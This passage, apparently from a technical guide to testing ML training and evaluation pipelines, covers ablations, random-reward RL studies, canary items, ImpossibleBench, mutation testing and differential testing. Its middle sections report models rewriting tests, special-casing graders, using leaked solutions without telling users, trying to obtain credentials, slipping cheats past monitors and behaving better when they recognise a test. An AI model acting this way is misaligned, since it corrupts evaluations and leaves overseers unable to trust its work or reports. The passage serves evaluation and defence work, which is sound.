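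The engineer has to write down the expected fall before the run, because it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards. Suppose an agent with a search tool answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and the engineer estimates that the model could answer about 40% from memory. Without the tool, the score should fall by about 30 points. If it falls by only one point, there are several possible explanations:

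- The tool was already broken. Its raw output will show this.
- The tool is redundant, because the model knows more of the answers than the engineer thought. Questions about invented facts, which appear only in the search index, would still need the tool.
- The metric doesn't depend on the tool, because the grader accepts nearly anything. The engineer can check by submitting wrong answers.

These explanations can overlap. For example, an agent with a broken search tool can score 70% only if the model remembers enough answers or a lax grader accepts enough wrong ones.

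The full procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the expected score without the component, and check that the test has enough questions to detect the expected fall.
2. Run a solver that already has the right answers and confirm that it gets full marks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend this as proof that the tasks are solvable.
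3. Remove the component, and check in the logs that it is really gone. If the software ignores the "off" setting, the score stays flat for that reason alone.
4. Compare the two versions on the same questions, with several random seeds if the comparison involves training.
5. If the score falls less than predicted, work out whether the component is broken, redundant or irrelevant to the metric.

The table lists common degraded controls. For the shuffled-label control, the engineer shuffles the labels across the whole dataset before any processing and grades the model against them.

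| Control | Expected score | What a higher score exposes | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Share of the commonest label | Test labels reach the model during preparation or training | Labels that were wrong from the start |
| Blank input | Chance | Questions give away their answers, or the real input never arrives | Input that arrives damaged but usable |
| Random reward | The model's score before training | Gains that don't come from the reward | Reward code that is only partly right, or that a model can exploit |
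| Agent that does nothing | Zero, except where inaction is correct | Credit for an untouched environment or an empty file | Credit for wrong work |
| Constant answer | Share of questions with that answer | A lopsided answer key, or a judge that accepts filler | Errors specific to particular questions |
| Weaker model or simple script | Well below a strong model | Software that does the model's work for it | Faults that affect both equally |

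Blank input is the control that Asadi and colleagues used when they removed the images from visual benchmarks.

### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests agents in simulated customer service. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, for example, and the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

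*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for 14 language models on 50 of the airline tasks. At least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. If both studies graded the tasks the same way, an agent that does nothing would pass 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), while GPT-5 passed 15. GPT-5 would then have failed at least four tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing.

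Higher scores are hard to interpret too. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks, which could include anywhere from eight to 27 of the 31 tasks that require action. Separate scores for tasks that do and don't require action would show the actual number.

The same control can find outright bugs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The harness's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

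Constant answers are a good test for language model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, including one that gave judges a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these non-answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Those judges are old, but the test takes very little computation, and a team that skips it may discover the fault only after training a model against the judge. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

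A simple script can stand in for a very weak model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the model handled retries, pagination and data cleaning, so the choice of model had little effect on the score.

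The grader was also faulty because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

### Training on coin tosses

Random reward is harder to interpret than the other controls. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that it changed accuracy, even though its J is zero, for which the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts only drift and roughly constant accuracy. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, with five different rewards.

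| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Assigning rewards at random or rewarding wrong answers gave Llama and OLMo 2 models little benefit and made some of them worse. A team that tested only Qwen could have reported a 21-point gain with reward code that returned random values.

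Much of the gain came from a behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it has no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also raised the score to 64.4% without any training, by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python."

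Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the models before training than official or standardised evaluations did, and some models scored worse after training than their correctly measured starting scores. Part of the cause may be the chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's official template substantially lowers the scores of its base models, which were never trained with it. Training can then add many points just by getting the model used to the format.

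None of this explains how coin tosses could push a model in any particular direction, and researchers still disagree about that.

### Clipping and entropy

Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its earlier value, typically 1.2. A rare token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Coin-toss rewards raise and lower tokens' probabilities equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens, so the model moves towards what it already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared, although the results varied a lot between random seeds.

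In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues reported the opposite. In their runs, the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Under random rewards, the ordinary part has no preferred direction, so its sum over T updates grows roughly as √T, while the sum of a consistent bias grows as T. A bias 17 times smaller could therefore match it after about 290 (17²) updates. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence.

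Chen and colleagues also tested whether falling entropy explains the gains. Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are, and clipping reduces it under random rewards. But entropy rose in the unclipped runs that improved, so falling entropy can't be the general cause.

They suggest instead that strong models benefit because most of their attempts are right, so coin tosses do less damage. They define the damage as the total advantage that right attempts lose compared with correct rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. With c right attempts in a group of G, the expected damage is c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 if eight attempts are right and 1.75 if either 14 or two are right, so the formula doesn't favour strong models over very weak ones. Correct rewards would have given the right attempts this same total advantage, so on average coin tosses remove all of it. Less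 damage may explain why strong models have steadier curves, but not why the curves rise.

### Memorised benchmarks

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed no problems word for word.

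They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, while inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly destroyed the model's ability. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the retrieval of memorised solutions in models trained on spurious rewards to a group of middle layers.

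The original results fit this explanation fairly well. On AIME 2024, random reward raised the score by 10.2 points and correct reward raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

But memorisation is only part of the explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports similar effects on reasoning tasks with no sign of contamination, and argues that they depend on whether the model was already good at the task. Chen and colleagues found gains in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs, and take this as evidence against contamination. This evidence is weak because both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500. Their smaller Qwen model is more informative. It may also have been contaminated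 but didn't improve as much, so contamination doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Narrow and broad prompts

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on different sets of questions. The model improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems. With 10,000 varied user requests, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Their explanation is that a narrow set repeats the same questions, so chance rewards keep strengthening the answers the model already gives most often, whereas a broad set rewards every kind of behaviour and the model's outputs become more random.

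Narrow training can also do serious damage. After about 400 steps of random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but lost only about three points on a test of general knowledge. The idea that random rewards make a model's usual answers more likely doesn't easily explain this drop, because that should help a model that gets 86% right, unless it was much worse at the 100 training problems. The narrow and broad training sets also differed in subject and size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

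### The same attempts and the same coin tosses

The models in these experiments differ both in what they know and in the attempts they produce during training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences using two checkpoints (saved states) of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of attempts at newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of attempts, with the same rewards, and ran each combination 16 times.

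| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of attempts, so some property of the learner matters, not just the quality of the attempts. In one run, the later checkpoint reached 80% by training on attempts from a model that was right 2.5% of the time. The problems were new, so the checkpoint can't have been recalling their answers.

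Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A meaningless question has no right answer to reinforce, so training must have brought out a way of working that the model already had. The researchers acknowledge that this could be something shallow, such as a more reliable way of choosing tokens. They haven't identified which property of the later checkpoint makes the difference.

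### What a rising curve proves

Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn independently of the answers carries no information about which answers are right. Accuracy can still rise with such a reward, so a rising accuracy curve doesn't show that the reward code works. If the team measured the starting score correctly, the curve shows that training changed the model in a way that helps on that benchmark.

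The logged reward is a bit more informative. When coin tosses decide the reward, it stays near 0.5 however accurate the model becomes, so a steady rise rules out pure noise, but the reward can also rise when the answer key is wrong.

A better measure is the gap between a run with the real reward code and a run with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points from correct rewards, only 7.7 more than from random ones. The earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones, so useless reward code would be obvious. This suggests running the test on a model that gains little from random rewards, even if the team plans to train a different model.

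Inverting the reward is another useful check. If accuracy rises under both the normal and the inverted reward, the reward isn't causing the increase.

Even a wide gap shows only that the reward code is better than chance. A verifier that rejects a third of correct answers would pass this test easily.

### Weaker models as detectors

The results for Llama and OLMo showed that the random reward was useless, but the results for Qwen did not. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar contrast from a study that inverted the rewards for a fixed share of questions. With 40% inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted.

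A bug is easiest to detect with a model that can do the task but can't easily cope with the fault, so a weaker model can be a more sensitive detector than a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bug garbles 10% of the questions in a test. A strong model normally gets 95% right and still answers 90% of the garbled questions it would otherwise get right, so its score falls by 0.1 × 0.1 × 95, or about 1 point. A weaker model normally gets 60% right and still answers 40% of such questions, so its score falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 60, or 3.6 points. A very weak model that normally gets 10% right, with the same 40% recovery rate, loses only 0.6 points because it has few correct answers to lose.

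A weak model's failure doesn't prove there is a bug, because a good test should be harder for weak models. In ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues repaired the grader and made the models do the work themselves. Claude Fable 5 then scored 0.974, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored zero. Fable's score shows the repaired test can be passed. But the zeros are ambiguous, because a model that couldn't write out the whole cleaned set of records would fail however well it had handled the unreliable data service.

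The researchers tried to separate these abilities with an intermediate version, in which software did the mechanical work and each model only decided whether to retry or skip after a fault. This version didn't separate them, because the models never chose to skip in 120 episodes.

To distinguish a bug from a lack of ability, an engineer can run the same weak model on the same questions in an older or simpler pipeline. If the model succeeds there, ability isn't the problem. Qwen's base models, for example, looked less capable than they were until researchers removed the chat template. An engineer can also check which tasks agents fail. Zhu and colleagues note that if agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

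### When removing a component shows nothing

Ablations usually change one component at a time, so they can miss faults that hide each other. When Zhang and colleagues repaired only ComtradeBench's grader, every model still tied because the surrounding software was doing the task for them. If they made the models do the task but kept the old grader, the grader obscured the differences between models. An engineer who tried each repair separately might have concluded that neither component mattered.

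Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten components give 45 pairs to remove and 1,024 combinations in all. Preregistering a prediction doesn't solve this problem either. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a stress test, and its result matched their prediction under the grader they had chosen in advance, but the effect disappeared when they graded the same runs against the true records.

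Each ablation of a component that affects training needs a new training run. Shorter runs save computation but can mislead. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to gain from random rewards only after about 100 steps, so a 50-step test would have suggested that they had no effect.

Variation between runs is another problem. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, the later OLMo 2 checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards over eight runs. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged no more than about 22%. If high and low results are equally likely, three runs have a one-in-four chance of all giving the same outcome, which a team could easily mistake for a reliable result.

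A capable model may compensate for an ablation. Shao and colleagues tested how much Qwen's habit of writing Python mattered by withholding the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". This eliminated the gain from rewarding boxed answers. But when they rewarded wrong answers, the model improved as much on MATH-500 as it had without the ablation, perhaps because training strengthened other useful habits, such as repeating itself less. The gain did shrink on harder benchmarks, so an ablation is more likely to reveal a component's contribution on difficult questions, where the model has fewer other ways to succeed.

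## Canaries and seeded faults

Besides removing parts of the pipeline in an ablation, engineers can add something whose correct outcome they know in advance, such as a test item. They call this a canary and treat any other outcome as an alarm. A seeded fault is a bug that engineers insert on purpose to find out whether their checks would catch it.

### Three things called a canary

A canary string is a long random identifier that marks test data. The developers of a benchmark put it in every file of questions and ask other developers to keep any document that contains it out of their training data. Test data may have leaked into training if a search of the training data finds the string, or if a trained model can complete it. The chance of guessing 12 missing hexadecimal digits is about 1 in 280 trillion, so a model that supplies them has almost certainly seen the string. It may not have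 seen the questions, because the string can also appear on pages that only discuss the benchmark. A worse failure occurs when someone copies the questions to a forum without the string, because a developer can then remove every marked file and still train on the test.

A canary item is a question or task with a known outcome that engineers mix into an evaluation or a set of training problems. If a model gets a score on it that an honest model could not get from a working grader, either the model cheated or the grader is faulty. A canary can raise a false alarm if it is badly made and an honest answer passes, and it can miss a problem if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual.

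In a canary release, a small share of users gets a new version of the software first. A difference in errors, complaints or quality scores between that group and everyone else signals a possible fault. This method misses faults that appear only under unusual conditions and faults the model recovers from well enough to keep the scores level. Anthropic's canary releases did not catch its serving bugs in 2025.

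A developer that says it uses canaries may mean canary releases, which can reveal a faulty server, or canary strings, which can reveal leaked test questions. Neither kind can reveal the problem that the other detects.

### Items an honest model must fail

Some canary items are impossible to pass honestly. For example, a programming task might come with one test that requires a function to return 4 for the input 2 and another that requires it to return 5 for the same input. A wrong-key item is an ordinary question with a deliberately false answer in the answer key.

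Suppose a model answers 95% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. It will match a wrong key about 1.7% of the time. On 20 such items, it would get three or more matches by chance less than once in 200 tests. A model that guessed at random would match about five of the 20, so the alarm works best with strong models.

The engineer should pick the false answer at random. A model could make a tempting mistake honestly, and if somebody has already published the mistake, the model might work out that the key contains it. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes an accidental case of the second problem, in which Claude Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer to a training task was wrong. The model suspected that the key would reward that answer anyway, and reasoned that an honest answer would reduce its reward.

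### ImpossibleBench

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built contradictory tasks from two programming benchmarks by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter the unit tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one, and a "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The resulting set has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic exercises, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions.

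In the prompt, the researchers told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. But the models could edit the test files, submit several attempts and see which tests had failed. Since no correct program could pass, the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted calls and returned a different answer the second time, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

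The rates depended heavily on the set-up.

| Change | Model | Conflicting tasks from | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% → 12% |
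| One submission instead of several | Average of all models | SWE-bench | 38% → 33% |

The option to stop and the instruction that let a model declare a failed retrieval both worked by giving the model something else to do. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original benchmark.

Because the rates vary so much, a canary has to run with the same prompt, tools and feedback as the evaluation it protects. A team that tested GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench with the strictest prompt would have seen a rate of 1% and could easily have concluded that its other evaluations were safe.

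### Newer models

Later models still cheat on such tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested exploited flaws in their instructions or grading, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of these exploits.

*Section 4a*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hack rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would be consistent with each model trying 40 problems once. If so, the 7.5-point gap between the models without the prompt is smaller than its standard error of about 11 points.

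In September 2026, Anthropic described a related test in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. During the model's training, Anthropic had found computer tasks that opened at a login screen but provided no password, so the model was rewarded for guessing one. Anthropic then set up similar login screens in environments that hadn't had this problem in training. Every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of its runs.

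An audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or allowed it. Anthropic had tested new environments for such loopholes, but with older models that couldn't find some of them. A weaker model can be better for detecting a bug that a strong model would compensate for, but it may miss a loophole that only a strong model can exploit.

The canary's software can also be faulty. Anthropic published incorrect numbers for an impossible-tasks evaluation in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and did not correct the card until September.

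### Finding the cause of an impossible pass

If a model passes an item it should fail, the answer may have leaked into its training data, the grader may be broken, or the model may have exploited the test. Three checks help distinguish these causes.

| Check | Leaked answer | Broken grader | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an honest solution and an empty one | Both fail | At least one may pass | Both fail |
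| Replace the planted answer with a new, unpublished one | Passes stop | Passes continue | Passes continue |
| Hide the tests and answer files | Passes continue | Passes continue | Passes mostly stop |

The first check needs no model, so it should be run first. Zhong and colleagues used it on their SWE-bench tasks and removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original fix or an empty one passed. They couldn't use it on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

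Memorising the real fix doesn't help a model pass a contradictory test, because that fix fails the test. A leak matters for these tasks only if the altered test itself has leaked. If an item's answer key is wrong, a model that has memorised the key will give the same wrong answer.

The answer can also leak through the test environment. When Cursor, which makes programming software, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the model's score fell from 91.16% to 82.03% under a stricter harness. Cursor acknowledges that its own model's standard score on SWE-Bench Pro reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. A team can't rely on the model to report such a leak. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 programming tasks with the solution left in the files, the model used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

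Reading the transcripts can settle many of the remaining cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared ways of detecting exploitation and found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and that extra hidden tests added little.

### Known cheats as a test of the monitor

Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a known cheat, so the transcripts can serve as seeded faults for testing a monitor. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors this way. The two models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

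One of those tasks was to stop Django's database code from using two outdated option names. The altered test required the code to use an outdated name over the new one when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers have long tested their checks by planting small bugs, called mutants, and counting how many the checks catch. *DeepMutation* (2018) applied the idea to deep learning by planting faults in training data, training programs and finished models. A mutant is "killed" if running the test data reveals a difference between the faulty model and the original; otherwise it survives.

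DeepCrime, a later tool, uses more realistic faults. Its developers proposed 35 types based on real bugs and implemented 24, according to *DeepMetis* (2021). These types include changes to the training data, the loss function and the starting weights. The tool plants each fault before training and compares the results statistically, because even two correct training runs give slightly different models.

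Limozin and colleagues repaired two OpenRLHF bugs that would differ in how easily a test of final scores could catch them if they were seeded deliberately. With three runs each of the buggy and repaired code, the optimizer bug changed the average score by about ten standard errors, so the test would easily catch it. The loss-averaging bug changed the average by only about one standard error, so the test would miss it. An engineer would need about 18 training runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the loss-averaging bug.

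More runs don't help if the fault has no effect on the score, as when colour channels are swapped in both training and testing. The engineer then needs a different check, such as looking at the images that reach the model.

Ben Braiek and Khomh tested a debugger that monitors training as it happens. They planted one fault in each of a set of clean training programs, and also tried the debugger on 20 programs with real bugs, half from Stack Overflow and half from fixes on GitHub. Including real bugs was sensible because planted ones may be easier to catch.

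### Estimating how many bugs remain

Seeded faults can also give an estimate of how many real bugs the checks have missed. Suppose engineers plant 20 bugs and their checks catch 15, a rate of 75%. The same checks also find six real bugs. If they catch real bugs at the same rate, the total number of real bugs is about

6 / (15/20) = 8,

which leaves two still hidden. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

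With only 20 planted bugs, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 53% to 89%, which corresponds to between one and five hidden bugs. That range would be wider if it also accounted for chance in which real bugs the checks found.

The estimate also assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. The monitor results show how large the error can be when they are easier. Suppose a monitor flags 60 real cheats on complex tasks. Engineers who used its catch rate on simple tasks, about 88%, would estimate that it had missed about eight. But if it catches only 50% on complex tasks, it has missed 60.

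Absorption makes the estimate too optimistic. If a pipeline has eight ordinary bugs and 12 that the model absorbs completely, the checks might find six of the ordinary bugs and none of the others. The formula would still give a total of eight bugs, when there are actually 20 and the checks missed 14.

Planted bugs are likely to be easier to find than real ones. Engineers usually model them on reported bugs, which excludes any that nobody noticed. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime plants only one fault at a time, whereas real cases can combine several, which can hide each other. A bug planted after training can also be easier to notice. For example, swapping the colour channels at that point lowers the score at once, because the network hasn't adapted to the swap. To imitate a bug that the network has adapted to, the engineer has to plant it and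 then train the model again.

A better estimate would therefore use separate catch rates for different kinds of bug. Engineers could also put back old bugs that went unnoticed for a long time, such as the one in DeepSpeed. If the checks catch none of the planted bugs of some kind, the formula divides by zero, and the team can't estimate how many real bugs of that kind remain.

### If the model recognises the plant

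A model that recognises a canary item may behave well only on that item. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. These results suggest that the low rate on planted tasks overstates the model's honesty elsewhere, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

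Anthropic reports that its models don't always say when they recognise a test, so reading a model's reasoning won't reliably show whether it did. METR (2026) says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable behaviours, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

The objection is serious for canaries that measure a model's honesty, but it applies mainly to good results. If a model passes an impossible task, something is wrong whether or not it knew it was being tested. A canary can also expose a grader that accepts everything even if the model recognises the test, since honest answers pass too. Items with a deliberately wrong answer key are hard to recognise because the question itself is normal. For contradictory tasks, engineers can add a line like peralice's and measure the change, or use real tasks with flaws that nobody planted.

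Recognition isn't a problem for most seeded faults, because they test checks such as unit tests and comparisons of training curves, which work the same way whether a fault is planted or real. Faults planted in a tool's results are an exception, because the model reads them and might recognise them as planted.

### Keeping planted bugs out of production

Engineers may also forget to remove a planted bug. This is more dangerous than leaving in ordinary test code, because they choose planted bugs that are hard to notice, and a model trained with one may learn from it. Items with wrong answer keys are a particular risk because they reward wrong answers if they end up in training data.

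The safest approach is to plant faults only in a separate copy of the pipeline, then delete the copy and any model trained in it. The team should list every planted fault, and the release process should block any version of the code or data that contains one. To confirm that a fault is gone, engineers should compare the code and data directly with the clean version, because the model may have absorbed the fault and still score normally.

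Some faults, such as requests that go to the wrong server, may appear only in the production system. To test whether its alarms catch such a fault, a team can plant it in a small share of internal traffic and set it to expire automatically. If no alarm goes off, the team has found a gap in its checks with little harm to users.

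## Differential testing and runtime checks

A planted fault has a known effect, but for most of a pipeline nobody knows the correct output in advance. Differential testing doesn't require knowing it. An engineer gives two implementations the same input and investigates any difference between their outputs, because two correct implementations should agree.

Differential testing suits absorbed bugs because the comparison can be made before the model adapts to them. Suppose two image networks start with identical weights, but one receives pictures with swapped colour channels. Their first-layer outputs differ on the first picture, even though their scores may be the same after a week of training. Limozin and colleagues needed full training runs to see the gap between OpenRLHF and verl in the final scores, but a difference in the gradients reaching the two optimizers would have been visible at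 the first step.

### Comparing a single training step

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses differential testing to check distributed training. It compares a program that splits a model across several GPUs with a reference that runs the same model on a single GPU, where the code is simpler and less likely to be wrong.

1. The engineer writes short annotations that record how the program divides each tensor (array of numbers) among the GPUs.
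2. TTrace gives both programs the same starting weights and the same data, and runs each for one training step.
3. It records the inputs and outputs of each layer or part of a layer, the gradients, and the weights after the update.
4. It joins the pieces from different GPUs into full tensors. If two GPUs hold copies that should match but don't, it reports the conflict at once.
5. It compares each full tensor with its counterpart in the reference and flags any difference above a threshold.

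One early fault can make every later tensor differ, so it makes sense to start looking at the first mismatch in the order of computation. To confirm the location, TTrace can overwrite the inputs of every layer with identical tensors in both programs. An error in one layer then can't affect later layers, so only the faulty layer still differs from its counterpart.

To produce identical inputs, TTrace derives a seed from the tensor's name, generates the whole tensor, and gives each GPU its slice. Setting the same random seed on every GPU wouldn't make the inputs identical, because each GPU holds only part of a tensor.

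Checking every layer matters because a network can compensate for an error even without training. One of the bugs selected the wrong word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The error was large in the first few layers, but the correct layers after them gradually compensated for it, so comparing only the final outputs could have missed the bug.

### Telling a bug from rounding

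Two correct implementations of the same computation rarely produce identical numbers. In the 16-bit bf16 format, for example, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice, rounding each time, therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Splitting a model across GPUs changes the order of the additions, so small differences are normal.

TTrace measures the mismatch between a reference tensor A and its counterpart B as

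relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A single fixed limit on this error would work badly, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and different parts of a model use different number formats.

Let u be the machine epsilon, the relative size of one rounding error (below 1% for bf16). Roughly speaking, each layer multiplies the error it receives by some factor C and adds about u of its own. After L layers the total is about

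u × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(L−1)).

The total is L × u if C is 1, but about 138,000 × u after 100 layers if C is 1.1, and rounding error would then hide any bug. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that C is very likely to be close to 1 for a transformer layer with standard random starting weights, and that it gets closer as the layer gets wider, so the errors should grow only in proportion to depth. The proof doesn't cover other architectures or weights that training has already changed, so the method also relies on measurement.

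TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with a random change of about u in the input. The difference between these runs shows how large a rounding error can become by each layer, and TTrace uses it to set that layer's threshold. In models of up to 128 layers, the differences between correct programs stayed within a small multiple of u. The two bugs that the researchers plotted caused errors of about 100 times u, which in bf16 is the same order of magnitude as the tensor itself. A fault can evidently make some tensors almost entirely wrong while the loss still looks normal.

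TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, NVIDIA's widely used training software. It found the embedding bug in 54 seconds, whereas the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the reference.

Those 11 bugs were already known, so the stronger evidence comes from three new bugs that TTrace found when the researchers tried different combinations of parallel techniques on the latest stable versions. NVIDIA confirmed all three. One left the layer norms unsynchronised between GPUs, much like the fault in BLOOM.

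Wen and colleagues use a similar rule at Amazon. They measure how much two runs of the same program differ, and how much the reference differs between 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and take the larger as the noise level. A component fails if the error in its gradients is more than four times the noise level. The error reached 3.44 times the noise level in steps without a known defect, and was at least 4.35 times in the defective steps that failed. This gap is much narrower than in TTrace's examples. The 4.35 figure is also weak evidence of the test's sensitivity, because a defect with an error below four times the noise level would have passed and so would not be counted.

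Checks against a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems in the study, while tests of whole training runs were the first to find only one.

### Comparing the data and the whole run

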